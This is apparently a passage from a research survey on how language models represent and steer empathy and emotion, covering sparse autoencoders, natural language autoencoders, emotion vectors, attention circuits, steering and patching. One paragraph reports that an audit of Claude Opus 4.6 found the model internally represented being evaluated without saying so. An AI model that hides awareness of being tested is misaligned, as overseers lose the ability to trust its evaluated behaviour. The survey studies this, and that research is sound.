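The case against SAEs is weaker for steering than for detection. Arad and colleagues (2025) found that many units reflect the input well but hardly affect the output, and that steering improves two- to threefold when researchers select the units that do affect it. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, and the May 2026 issue of *Circuits Updates* reports that a unit's connections to later layers predict whether steering with it will work. So part of SAEs' poor record at steering comes from choosing units by their labels. This matters a lot for empathy, because a unit labeled "empathy" may only respond to the word "sympathetic".

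In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, questions whether researchers need these dictionaries and argues that they can study neurons directly. SAEs rest on the assumption that models pack many unrelated concepts into each neuron, which Cammarata considers mostly a misreading of early evidence. A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B estimated that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or the negative side of a neuron's range) have one main function. Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the essay in *I Can See Everything*, considers it important but objects that the 90% isn't comparable with the much lower earlier estimates. If Cammarata is right, Shu and colleagues, who criticize the emotion neurons of earlier studies for mixing unrelated meanings, had less reason than they thought to prefer SAE units. However, the essay's claim is strongest for large models, and the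 models in the empathy studies are smaller.

### Translating activations into text

Anthropic did much of the early work on SAEs, and its interpretability team long aimed to break models into understandable components and explain how they interact. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had turned to research likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proven difficult, while translating activations into text was proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translations, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

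One of these tools is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It is structured like an SAE, but with a written description in place of the list of units. A copy of the language model, the verbalizer, receives one activation and writes a description of it. Another copy, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning trains both to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original.

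The descriptions became more informative during training in three Claude models. They included facts that a model had inferred about a user, such as gender or occupation. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they showed cases where the model represented that it was being evaluated but did not write this.

Sentence descriptions are appealing for studying empathy because one sentence can combine information that an SAE would spread over several units with separate labels. "The user is grieving and wants to talk about the dog," for example, includes an emotion, its cause and a need. But training rewards only reconstruction, whether or not the description is true, and the verbalizer is a language model that can write a plausible sentence about grief from very little evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other methods.

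The Jacobian lens is a more modest tool that gives words instead of sentences. It estimates how a small change in the activation at a given layer would affect the model's later output, averaged over many tokens, and lists the words that the activation favors. In the October 2026 issue of *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe an improved version that groups similar activations and drops the groups with noisy estimates, which more reliably finds the intermediate concepts a model uses in its reasoning. Because the lens outputs only words, it has the same difficulty as the GPT-2 units with a reply that is kind but uses no words associated with kindness.

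Researchers can also use natural language autoencoders to test the descriptions they produce. A researcher could take the description of the activation just before the reply about the dog, change "grieving" to "asking a routine question", and have the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. Subtracting the original version's activation from the edited version's gives a direction. If adding that direction to the model's activations made the reply colder, the word "grieving" would describe something the model uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained autoencoders for several open models, so researchers could try this without access to Claude.

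## Following the signal from the user's message to the reply

When a user writes that their dog died this morning, a model that replies kindly has to at least detect the user's grief and prepare a reply that usually expresses a different emotion, such as warmth or concern. Detecting the grief depends on tokens in the user's message, while preparing the reply depends on the tokens where the reply is formed, so the activation at one layer and one token can show only part of the process. Depending on where researchers look, they could label either a direction that tracks grief at the end of the message or one that tracks warmth at the start of the reply "the empathy direction".

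Sofroniew and colleagues followed emotion concepts through both stages in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They studied emotions in general, so their results are relevant to empathy mainly when a reply responds to someone else's emotion.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The work began with a list of 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, the model wrote 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, about 205,000 stories in total. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so a story about nervousness had to convey it through details such as sweaty palms.

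The researchers averaged each story's activations from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. Averaging again over the 1,200 stories for emotion $e$ gives $\bar h_e$. From this they subtracted the average over all the emotions:

$$v_e = \bar h_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \bar h_{e'}$$

Things unrelated to emotion could still affect projections onto these vectors. To reduce this, the model also wrote dialogues with no emotional content, on subjects like code and geography. The researchers computed the principal components of the activations on these dialogues, which are the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. They kept enough components $p_1, p_2, \dots$ to cover half of the variance and removed whatever part of each emotion vector lay along them:

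$$v_e^{\text{clean}} = v_e - \sum_i (v_e \cdot p_i)\, p_i$$

If activations had two numbers and neutral text varied mostly along (0, 1), removing that direction would turn the vector (3, 2) into (3, 0). This cleaning made the projections fluctuate less from token to token, but the main findings held without it.

The list includes "empathetic", "compassionate" and "sympathetic". When the researchers sorted the vectors into ten clusters, these three were in a cluster of 15 that also included "grateful", "hopeful" and "relieved". The "empathetic" vector comes from stories about a character who feels empathetic, so it differs from a direction built on replies that raters scored for empathy.

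Sofroniew and colleagues then projected a large collection of other documents and conversations onto the vectors. The passages with the highest projections on a vector illustrated its emotion. Each vector also raised the scores of tokens related to its emotion, such as "grief", "tears" and "lonely" for "sad". On twelve prompts that imply an emotion without naming it, including the one about the dog, the matching vectors generally stood out, and the "loving" vector was active on all twelve.

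A ban on emotion words, however, doesn't remove other words associated with an emotion. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested how well vocabulary alone could distinguish emotions, using static word vectors, which represent each word by the same list of numbers in every context. The original stories are not public, so the test used stories for 12 emotions that another researcher had generated with the same prompt. Averaged word vectors separated each emotion from the other eleven with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88 and picked the right emotion 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 8.3% for guessing. A method that can't process a sentence therefore recovers much of what the story-based evidence shows. According to the paper, word vectors can't reproduce evidence from steering or from prompts in which one quantity changes while the wording stays almost the same.

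Sofroniew and colleagues had run the second kind of test. In one template, a user reports taking some number of milligrams of Tylenol for back pain, with doses ranging from safe to dangerous. The activations of the emotion vectors changed with the dose. Only the number differed between prompts, so the model must have combined it with the drug.

### From the local sense of words to their context

In a second Tylenol prompt, a user says they feel great and all their pain is gone after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg, then asks for help getting more. At the digit that differs, the early layers show no clear difference in emotion. In later layers, the "terrified" vector is more active for 8,000 mg, and the gap is largest at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. The user is cheerful, so "terrified" can't describe the emotion they express. It fits the model's estimate of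 the danger, or the worried reply it is about to write.

Three other tests show a similar change with depth:

- A user has been married for ten years and says that things have lately been "hard" or "good". The rest of the message, about a big anniversary party, is identical. Early layers differ mainly at the changed word. Late layers keep some of the difference through the sentence about the party, and at the colon "happy" is much higher for the good marriage.
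- At the emotion word itself, early layers respond much the same to "feeling" and "not feeling" an emotion. By the late layers the negated version has dropped to near zero.
- In 16 scenarios, two people have different emotions and a later sentence refers back to both. When "her" refers to a calm friend, say, the vector for "calm" is low in early layers at that word and rises in later ones.

The early layers thus carry mostly the emotional sense of the words, and the later layers carry what those words mean in this conversation. If smaller models follow the same order, that would explain why, in Llama and Gemma, Jisun's direction for warmth peaked in an earlier layer than the one for understanding.

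Because of this order, a researcher's findings also depend on which layer they choose. For the dog message, a direction taken from an early layer would probably respond to "passed away" wherever it occurs, even in a request for help with an obituary's grammar. Sofroniew and colleagues worked mostly at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, because their tests suggested that layers around that depth represent the emotion that shapes the next words.

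### From the user's emotion to the reply's

In most prompts, the user's emotion is close to the emotion of a fitting reply, so a high "sad" activation could represent either one. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts to separate the two. In one, a user has put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency that a coworker recommended. In others, the user has had chest pains for weeks and is sure it's nothing, complains that the last response was useless, or has just learned that honey never spoils. They compared the activations at the period that ends the user's message with those at the colon.

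The emotion vectors' activations at the two positions were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.11). Activation of the "loving" vector rose from the period to the colon in all eight scenarios. The researchers suggest that the model prepares a caring response whatever the user expresses.

The rise is limited evidence of empathy because it also occurs when the user doesn't need comfort, such as when they have a boring sales report to write or a fact about honey to share. Part of the rise is probably a general warmth that goes with the assistant's role. A response to distress should be larger when the user is distressed, so measuring how much more "loving" rises for the user fired after fifteen years than for the user with the honey fact would separate that response from general warmth.

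The model then continued each conversation for 20 tokens, and the researchers averaged the activations over the reply. The colon predicted the reply's emotions with a correlation of 0.87, and the user's last token with 0.59. Squared, these correlations mean that the two positions account for about 76% and 35% of the variation in the reply. The correlation between the two positions was 0.11. The three correlations can hardly come from the same set of numbers, because the two positions would then jointly explain all of the variation in the reply. The 0.11 was probably calculated over a different selection of vectors or with different scaling. It still supports a difference between the two positions, but its exact size deserves little weight.

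Some link between the colon and the reply is inevitable, because the model computes the reply's first word from the activation at the colon. But that activation also predicts the average over 20 tokens, so the emotion of a reply is largely present before the model has written any of it.

Long transcripts show the same division at a finer scale. In one, an enthusiastic user writes a message full of exclamation marks and the assistant replies warmly. "Happy" is active for both speakers, while "calm" is almost absent from the user's message but active on the reply, including at the colon. In another, a user mixes technical terms nonsensically. "Afraid" rises where the model's reasoning is about whether the user is confused or unwell. "Loving" is negative over most of the businesslike text and positive where the reasoning turns to being patient and helpful. The amount of empathy found therefore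 depends on the token, even within one reply.

The base model, the version before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, can have the same highly active vectors as the trained model and still reply differently. In one prompt, a user has stopped talking to most people because the AI understands them better, and hopes it won't tell them to spend less time with it. The "empathetic" and "loving" vectors are highly active at the colon in both versions. The base model replies that it is honored by the user's trust, mentions some concern, and offers to help while keeping their "special connection". The trained model says directly that the isolation worries it. The two versions differ in other vectors, with "weary" and "gloomy" more active after training and "elated" and "jealous" less active. These differences are larger in later layers, which fits the idea that late layers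 at the colon reflect the tone of the coming reply.

### Separate vectors for the present and the other speaker

If the emotion at the colon belongs mostly to the assistant's reply, the user's emotion has to be somewhere else while the model writes. To look for it, Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues between a person and an AI, with a randomly chosen emotion for each. They could then build four kinds of vector for each emotion:

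| | Person's emotion | AI's emotion |
|---|---|---|
| **Read on the person's tokens** | present speaker | other speaker |
| **Read on the AI's tokens** | other speaker | present speaker |

The two "present speaker" vectors were very similar to each other, and so were the two "other speaker" vectors. But the vector for an angry present speaker was nearly perpendicular to the vector for an angry other speaker. The story-based vectors were closer to the present-speaker vectors. Replacing the roles with "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave almost the same result, so the model distinguishes the present speaker from the other speaker, regardless of which is the user or the assistant.

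The other-speaker vectors are the closest thing in this work to a mechanism for empathy, because they seem to contain part of a reaction to the other speaker's emotion. The vector for an angry other speaker is most similar to the present-speaker vectors for "sorry" (cosine 0.36), "guilty" and "docile". The vector for a frightened other speaker is most similar to a group that includes "valiant" and "vigilant", but also "afraid" and "trapped", which looks more like sharing the fear than soothing it. When the researchers added other-speaker vectors to the model's activations after a plain greeting, the model told the user they were safe with the "afraid" vector, apologized for the inconvenience with "angry", and told them not to worry with "nervous".

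Other results are harder to interpret as empathy. The nearest vectors for a happy other speaker are "astonished", "disgusted" and "horrified". For a nervous one, they are "impatient", "grumpy" and "irritated", although the steered reply was reassuring. Similarity between vectors is therefore an unreliable guide to how the model will respond. Across all the emotions, the pleasantness of the other speaker's emotion had no systematic relation to that of the matched emotion (r = 0.07). Intensity had a moderate inverse relation (r = −0.47), so an agitated other speaker tends to go with a calmer present one, which would also suit comforting somebody. But Claude wrote the dialogues, and the pattern could partly come from Claude following the random assignments less faithfully when they called for an odd combination.

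In a smaller model, the user's grief may therefore lie along one direction in the user's message and along another in the model's reply. If so, a probe trained on first-person messages would miss the grief when applied to reply tokens, even if the model represented it well there.

### The search for a lasting emotional state

A person who has just received bad news is still sad while reading a cheerful sentence. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a comparable direction in the model, one that would reflect a speaker's emotion at every token, even where the emotion has no bearing on the next word.

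The researchers wrote dialogues in which a preamble describes a character's emotion, and varied whether the character shows it. They trained a single classifier to pick the character's emotion from 15 options and tested it on a held-out tenth of the data, where random guessing would be correct 6.7% of the time.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The character expresses the emotion naturally | 71% |
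| The character hides it | 76% |
| The character discusses a neutral topic | 39% |
| The character writes a story | 76% |
| The character talks about other people | 83% |

The classifier scored better on hidden emotions than on expressed ones, but the researchers concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the synthetic dialogues. When they ran it over a large collection of natural documents, its scores were low overall, and the highest-scoring passages had little discernible emotional content. The original test did not reveal the problem because the held-out dialogues came from the same prompts and so shared the quirks. Cadile's near-perfect scores on 15 held-out pairs have the same weakness, and nobody has reported running those probes over ordinary text.

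Despite this failure, the model still has access to what the user said, because attention at any token can retrieve information from earlier ones. The model can look up "my dog passed away" whenever it is relevant without copying the grief into every activation. Apparently steady sympathy over a long conversation may therefore be many separate retrievals. The researchers also allow that the model may represent a state nonlinearly, which a linear probe would miss.

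The same project did find a representation of emotions that the context implies but the speaker doesn't show. The researchers generated dialogues for 210 pairs of a real and a displayed emotion, such as a desperate employee who stays calm with a coworker after a missed promotion. The resulting "deflection" vectors have very low cosines with the ordinary vectors for the same emotions. The one for desperation is active when a character is asked whether something is wrong and says it's just family stuff. Adding the one for sadness to a bereaved character's turn produced "I'm fine. I just need to be alone." A model that replies well to a user who insists they are fine would need something like this, though the researchers tested the vectors mainly on written characters and on the assistant's own turns. When a user insulted the assistant and it replied calmly, the vector for deflected anger was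 active on the reply and the ordinary anger vector was not.

### Attention and emotional drift during a reply

Bollepally and colleagues traced the user's emotion from the message to the reply in a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B. They gave it 200 opening messages from EmpatheticDialogues, 20 for each of ten emotions, with a system prompt that made it a medical assistant and asked for a reply of one or two sentences. They recorded the attention and activations at every step, and used the emotion directions from layer 11, where their probe had been most accurate.

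They first measured where the model attends as it writes. Averaged over all layers, 45% of the attention went to the system prompt and formatting, 35% to the marker that opens the text, 15% to the reply so far and 6% to the user's message. They called a token in the message emotion-related if its layer-11 activation had a cosine of at least 0.10 with the direction for the user's emotion. These tokens received 1.89 times as much attention per token as the rest of the message. Their share of attention was highest at layer 13, followed by layers 14, 15, 10 and 11, all close to where the probe worked best.

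The factor of 1.89 would mean more alongside the same calculation for directions unrelated to emotion. Words like "the" and "my" carry little information, so tokens about the topic of a message might also get nearly twice the average attention. Attention also shows only where a model reads from, as Bollepally and colleagues point out, and a token can receive a lot of attention without affecting the reply.

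They then measured how closely the reply matched the user's emotion. For a message and its reply, with $d_e$ the direction for the user's emotion, they define

$$\text{drift} = \cos(h_{\text{message}}, d_e) - \cos(h_{\text{reply}}, d_e)$$

The average cosine fell from 0.239 for messages to 0.125 for replies, and it fell in 77% of the 200 pairs. The size of the fall depended heavily on the emotion:

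| Kind of emotion | Average drift | Drift for each emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.03 | hopeful 0.017, grateful −0.070 |
| Sadness | 0.11 | devastated 0.166, sad 0.085, lonely 0.077 |
| Fear | 0.12 | afraid 0.140, terrified 0.135, anxious 0.086 |
| Anger | 0.25 | furious 0.269, angry 0.229 |

With 20 replies per emotion, the small differences could easily be due to chance, but the gap between the positive emotions and anger is large. Another version of the measurement recorded which of the ten directions each reply matched best. The best match was "grateful" in 85% of replies to grateful users, "furious" in 10% of replies to furious users, and "devastated" in none of the replies to devastated users.

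### Whether the drift is a loss of empathy

The cosine could fall because a good reply can carry a different emotion from the message, rather than because the model represents the user's emotion and then loses it on the way to the reply. Good replies to gratitude and hope carry roughly the same emotion, since sharing someone's pleasure is kind, and sympathy for a sad or lonely person tends to include some sadness. But a furious person gains little from a furious reply, and a good one might be steady, apologetic or concerned. Good replies would therefore produce the pattern in the table, with the least drift where sharing the emotion is welcome and the most where it isn't.

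The results from Claude are similar. The vectors closest to the one for an angry other speaker were "sorry" and "guilty", and the user's emotion at the end of the message barely predicted the emotion at the start of the reply. These would count as large drift by the measure that Bollepally and colleagues use.

A further limit is that they got the cosines of 0.239 and 0.125 by running the message and the finished reply through the model separately, as plain text, so the user's message is absent when the model processes the reply. The 0.125 therefore measures the emotional tone of the reply on its own, and it can't show whether the model kept track of the user's anger while writing. They also compared each token's activation during writing, with the whole conversation in place, and alignment generally fell toward the end of the reply, but the appendix has an unfilled placeholder where the values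 should be. Even a clear fall would be ambiguous, because the directions come from descriptions of people's situations, many of them in the first person. If Llama separates the two speakers as Claude does, it would represent the user's emotion along a different direction once the reply begins.

A reply that names the user's anger also complicates the measure. "You must be furious about the window" would probably have a fairly high cosine with the anger direction because it contains the word "furious", and it would get full marks for Interpretations under EPITOME. Low drift could thus come from good understanding or from an angry tone.

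Bollepally and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the drift and don't claim that it is lost empathy. A supportive response may rightly transform the user's emotion, or training may have given the model a preference for positive or neutral language, which the medical-assistant prompt may strengthen. Either would produce the table above. To tell the two apart, they suggest comparing the model's replies with those of human listeners, and EmpatheticDialogues already contains human replies. If those replies drift less from devastated users' emotion than the model's do, the model is probably flattening the emotion, but if they drift as much, the model's drift needs no further explanation.

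### Attention heads and neurons

The emotion represented in the activations changes between the message and the reply, and other studies examine which parts of the network produce this change. Each attention block has several heads, and each head separately determines which earlier tokens to read from and what information to copy. The feed-forward block, or MLP, has thousands of neurons, each of which adds its own fixed direction to the residual stream when active.

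Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, studied the first stage, recognizing an emotion, in ten models from five families. They used short accounts of emotional events, each written by someone who had chosen their own emotion from a list of 13. They prompted each model to name the emotion as its next word and analyzed only the accounts for which it answered correctly.

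Tak and colleagues copied activations at the last token from one account into the processing of another with a different emotion, and counted how often the model's answer changed to the first account's emotion. In a 16-layer Llama model, copying the full residual stream worked from about layer 10 onward. This alone doesn't show which layers process the emotion, because the stream in late layers contains what all the earlier layers wrote. Copying only the output of the attention blocks is more informative, and it worked only around layers 9 to 11. Copying the output of the feed-forward blocks worked at slightly later layers. Layer 9 was also the first where the last token attended mainly to emotionally important words. They infer that a few middle layers gather emotional information from across the text into the last token, and that the feed-forward blocks then process it. They copied five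 adjacent layers at a time, so the layer boundaries are uncertain by a few layers.

Tak and colleagues also tested what the gathered information consists of. According to appraisal theory in psychology, an emotion depends on how a person evaluates what happened, including whether it was pleasant and who caused it. They found directions for such judgments and added them at layer 9. Pushing toward "somebody else was responsible" produced more answers of "anger", and pushing away from it produced more "guilt". A model that applied such judgments to the user in the fictional conversation might distinguish a dog who died of old age from one who died after eating something the user had left out, and the two cases call for quite different replies.

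Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied the second stage, expressing an emotion, in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*. They used Llama-3.2-3B, the same model as in the drift study. They wrote 160 neutral everyday scenarios, each with a good, a neutral and a bad outcome, and instructed the model to reply in each of six emotions. Subtracting the average of a scenario's six versions from each version removes the shared content and leaves the emotion.

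The researchers ranked neurons by multiplying each one's activation by how far its output points along the emotion direction. They ranked heads by switching off one at a time and recording how much the projection onto that direction fell. Removing the top two to four neurons in each layer sharply lowered the projection, and removing up to 128 lowered it little further. Heads followed a similar pattern. Removing random neurons or heads had almost no effect.

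This is good evidence that a few components write most of the signal along the direction. It is weaker evidence about the replies, because the researchers chose the components for their contribution to the projection and then used the same projection to measure the effect of removing them.

Wang and colleagues combined the top components into a "circuit" for each emotion, with an average of ten per block, or 560 in all. Different emotions shared few neurons (an average overlap of 0.056) and many more heads (0.454). They conclude that neurons are specific to an emotion while heads form shared pathways. But each layer of this model has 8,192 neurons and only 24 heads. Two random choices of ten heads would have about 42% in common, or 26% if overlap means the shared heads divided by all the heads in either set. The overlap in heads is therefore not far from chance, while the overlap in neurons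 is well above the roughly 0.1% expected by chance. The evidence for shared neurons may be better than the evidence for shared heads.

With no request for emotion in the prompt, activating the circuits produced the intended emotion in 99.65% of test replies, based on GPT-4o-mini's evaluation with manual checks. An ordinary instruction had reached 98.96%, so the gain is small.

*Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds a partly similar arrangement in models that take images as well as text. Earlier heads specialize in groups of emotions, and later heads handle all of them. Neurons in the earlier stage respond to causes of emotion, such as killing, and neurons in the later stage respond to the emotion itself, such as "angry". Shu and colleagues reported the same order for sparse units in text models, where units that respond to evacuations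 come before units that respond to fear.

These circuits connect a described event to the name of an emotion, or an instruction to a tone. A caring reply to a grieving user requires connecting the user's emotion to a different emotion in the reply, and none of the three studies traces that connection. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the instruction determines the tone regardless of the event, so the model may have to answer angrily when a colleague's product launch goes well.

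In their second model, Qwen2.5-7B, instructions to reply in a given emotion worked 84% to 96% of the time for all six emotions. Adding the emotion directions to the activations worked more than 92% of the time for happiness and surprise, but less than 5% of the time for anger, sadness, fear and disgust. The researchers suspect that safety training makes the model resist negative emotions that nobody asked for. If Llama's training has a similar but weaker effect, it would explain some of the drift between a devastated user's message and the model's reply, and a sadder reply might have been kinder.

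## Changing the direction to see whether replies change

A probe can find a pattern that accompanies kind replies, and tracing can follow it from the user's message to the reply. Neither shows that the reply would have been different without the pattern. To test that, researchers change the activations while the model runs and compare the results with an unedited run.

### Adding, removing and copying

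In steering, the researcher takes a direction $d$ from one set of texts, picks a layer, and lets the model reply to new prompts while adding a multiple of $d$ to the activation $h$ at that layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

The researcher compares the scores of these replies with those of replies produced at α = 0 and with random directions of the same length, because adding any large vector changes the text. If only the empathy direction raises the score, adding it is enough to raise that model's scores, even if the model doesn't normally use that direction.

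Ablation tests whether the model needs the direction. With $d$ scaled to length 1, the researcher subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\, d$$

Removing the direction $d = (1, 0)$ from $h = (3, 4)$ leaves $(0, 4)$. Researchers often remove the direction at every layer and token, since later layers could otherwise add it back. If this reduces the empathy in the replies more than removing random directions does, the direction was necessary for part of that empathy.

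A projection of zero doesn't always mean the concept is absent. The 12 Phi-3 responses that Cadile scored all had negative projections, with the empathic ones less negative than the rest. Ablation would set all 12 projections to 0, which is more empathic on that scale than any of the original responses. A safer version sets the projection to its average value μ on ordinary text, so that $h' = h - (h \cdot d - \mu)\, d$.

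Activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another, is mainly a test of location. To locate empathy, run A uses a prompt where a sympathetic next word is expected, run B uses a mismatched prompt, and the measure $m$ is the model's preference for the sympathetic word over a callous one. Copying every activation separately takes 1,600 runs for a prompt of 50 tokens and a model of 32 layers, so researchers often use attribution patching, which estimates all the changes from one run on each prompt and one backward pass:

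$$\text{effect} \approx (h_A - h_B) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial h_B}$$

If $h_A - h_B = (2, -1)$ and the gradient is (0.5, −1), the estimated effect is 1 + 1 = 2. The estimate assumes that $m$ changes linearly between the two activations, which may not hold when the activations are far apart.

These tests can give different results for the same component. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) studies an attention head in Qwen2.5-7B that helps with sums about clock times. Restoring the head's original activation on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from removing it. But copying its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt did not make the model add. The copy raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21, while a control copy from a prompt that asked for the same operation raised it by 1.34. The head seems to carry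 broad context that the model needs, not the instruction to add. Similarly, a component could be necessary for kind replies without carrying anything specific to kindness.

### How hard to push

*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to choose α, which is to try a range of values, have people or a model judge the replies, and keep the best value. Values of α are hard to compare across studies because researchers scale their directions differently. A fairer unit is the gap between the average activations for high-empathy and low-empathy texts, measured along the direction. Steering by one gap moves a typical low-empathy activation as far along the direction as a typical high-empathy one.

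| Study | What the researcher adds | Largest α | Approximate push, in gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ha and colleagues | α × the raw difference of means | 2 | 2 |
| Chebrolu and colleagues | α × the raw difference of means | 2 (chosen value) | 2 |
| Jisun | α × the direction's standard deviation × a unit direction | 8 | 3 to 6 |
| Cadile, Qwen, layer 16 | α × a unit direction | 20 | 1.6 |
| Cadile, Phi-3, layer 12 | α × a unit direction | 20 | 3.8 |
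| Cadile, Dolphin, layer 12 | α × a unit direction | 10 | 10 |

Pushing too hard along a direction produces broken text, and the studies check for this in different ways. Jisun divides the number of distinct tokens in a reply by the total number and flags anything below 0.5. Gemma's replies fell to 0.13 when pushed along its direction for understanding at layer 40 with α = 8, so Jisun used the replies at α = 4 instead. Ha and colleagues used perplexity (lower is better) to measure how well steered Llama still predicted ordinary encyclopedia text. It rose from 8.04 to at most 8.40 at α = ±1, but reached 10.13 at α = 2 for the direction that adds questions.

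Neither check would catch a fluent reply that doesn't fit the conversation. In one exchange from Chebrolu and colleagues, someone said they were sledding with their roommates, and the steered model replied that they had "grown up into such an amazing person". Hsu and colleagues argue that a fixed α inevitably pushes too hard on some inputs and too little on others. Their method computes the strength from each activation and beat a fixed strength on nearly every combination of 11 tasks and four models. None of the tasks was about empathy, but the sledding reply looks like the problem they describe.

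### What counts as success in the game scenarios

Cadile steered three models in three scenarios, Food Delivery, The Protector and The Listener (which is about suicide), with five replies at each steering strength. The reported success rates are 65.3% for Qwen, 61.7% for Phi-3 and 94.4% for Dolphin. The paper doesn't define success or give a chance level.

Judging by the published rates, a success is probably a strength at which the replies moved the intended way, toward empathy for positive α and away from it for negative α. Cadile steered Qwen at eight nonzero strengths, and every published Qwen rate for a single scenario is a multiple of one eighth. Phi-3 had ten nonzero strengths, and all its rates are multiples of one tenth. If that definition is right, random variation in the replies would produce a success rate of about 50%.

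The Listener scored exactly 50% in Qwen and Phi-3 at every layer. Cadile suggests that models resist manipulation in safety-critical conversations and calls this good news for alignment. But a direction would also score 50% if it had no effect, or if it lowered empathy at every negative strength but couldn't raise replies already at the top of the scale. The published curves for this scenario are fairly flat, which makes it more likely that the direction had no effect.

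Qwen's 65.3% is the average over layers 12, 16 and 20, or 47 successes in 72. Without The Listener it is 35 in 48, or 73%, which is well above chance, though these aren't 48 independent tests because the steering strengths share one baseline. The printed examples also show a real change. At α = −10 Qwen notes the harassment in The Protector but goes on collecting coins, and at α = +10 it intervenes. However, the direction came from texts about the same scenarios, half of them written under a prompt about optimization, and the α = −10 reply is full of phrases like "strategic analysis". Steering may be restoring a style of talk along with the choice that goes with it.

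Dolphin's figure is the least reliable of the three. Cadile labels it as covering positive strengths only, but one of its entries is 83.3%, which is impossible with five replies at each of three positive strengths. At negative strengths, Dolphin returned empty text, fragments of code or the word "move" repeated. Only 30% to 50% of its replies were coherent. If that range covers all strengths equally, some of the replies pushed toward empathy must have been broken too, since they make up half of the steered replies.

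Cadile suggests that Dolphin collapses because it lacks safety training, which may make a model more robust to steering. The table above points to a simpler explanation, the size of the push. At α = 10 Dolphin received a push of about ten gaps at layer 12, while the largest push in Qwen at the same layer was about 2.6. Dolphin's activations vary much less along its direction, so the same α is a much larger change relative to that variation. Scale alone can't explain everything, because Phi-3 stayed mostly coherent at layer 8 with a push of nearly eight gaps, and negative strengths did more damage than positive ones. Repeating the experiment with equal pushes in gaps would separate the two explanations.

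### Sweeping the layers

Ha and colleagues chose layer 15 after a sweep in which Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B each replied to 200 posts for every combination of layer, strength and EPITOME mechanism. The layers ranged from 3 to 31 (27 for Qwen, which has only 28 layers). They tested whether α = +1 raised the matching score for every mechanism in every model.

In their full results, layer 19 passes the same test except at α = −1, where pushing against Explorations should have reduced Qwen's score but raised it from 0.32 to 0.40. Layer 15 is the only layer tested that moved every score the right way in both directions, but its effects weren't the strongest. At α = 2, the direction for Interpretations raised Qwen's score to 1.22 at layer 19, compared with 0.63 at layer 15.

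Results at the last layer were very different. In Mistral, adding the Emotional Reactions direction at layer 31 lowered that score from 1.03 to about zero whether α was +1 or −1. Adding the Interpretations direction changed its own score from 0.24 to 0 at α = −1 and to 1.45 at α = +1. Ha and colleagues suspect that activations at the last layer are too closely tied to the next token. The Emotional Reactions score fell to about zero in both directions, which suggests that the text had broken down. If the text also broke down with the Interpretations direction, the classifier gave broken text a high score for understanding.

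### How much warmth steering adds

Ha and colleagues and Jisun agree fairly well on Emotional Reactions (ER), the measure of warmth. At layer 15 and α = 1, Ha and colleagues raised the classifier's score by 0.08 in Llama, 0.10 in Qwen and 0.12 in Mistral, on a scale from 0 to 2. Their model judge's scores also rose, by 0.14 to 0.23. Llama's gain stayed positive when they drew new texts to compute the direction and when they changed the random seed for writing replies. The directions also worked to some extent on situations from EmpatheticDialogues, where the gain was 0.30 in Qwen but only 0.02 in Llama.

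Jisun had each model answer 50 prompts, 40 of them emotional, and compared α = 0 with α = 8. Dividing each gain by the model's natural gap, the difference in score between replies to emotional and to neutral prompts, gives the share of that difference that steering reproduces:

| Model | Gain in ER | Natural gap | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.29 | 1.10 | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.11 | 1.39 | 8% |
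| Gemma-2-9b | 0.05 | 1.29 | 4% |

The natural gap is a demanding standard because most of the replies were already sympathetic before steering. Even so, only Qwen's result looks like usable control. Its score rose steadily with α, and the gain was about five standard deviations above what 12 random directions of the same length produced. Llama's score rose only at layer 10, where the direction still reflects a lot of surface wording, and not at layer 5, which Jisun's correction for wording had picked. In Gemma, raising α as far as 24 added no more than 0.04.

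Adding an empathy direction also changed the replies much more than adding Jisun's first set of random directions did, but those random directions were shorter. When Jisun made them the same length as the direction for understanding, they changed the text about as much as it did. We therefore can't learn much about empathy from how much the text changes.

An ordinary instruction did better than steering. When Ha and colleagues asked the models to respond empathetically, ER rose by 0.30 in Llama, 0.22 in Qwen and 0.32 in Mistral. They present these figures as a reference for scale rather than a direct comparison, since the instructed models received their prompts in chat format and the steered ones received plain text. Still, there is little reason to edit activations if the only goal is warmer replies.

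### Patching single words

Chebrolu and colleagues used attribution patching to locate empathy before steering it. Their prompts ended in "Person B: That's", with one fitting and one unfitting next word. Layer 2 had the most influence for emotional support and layer 3 for emotional disclosure, each by a wide margin. The influence was concentrated in the last 15 tokens of the prompt, so they steered only those tokens at those layers.

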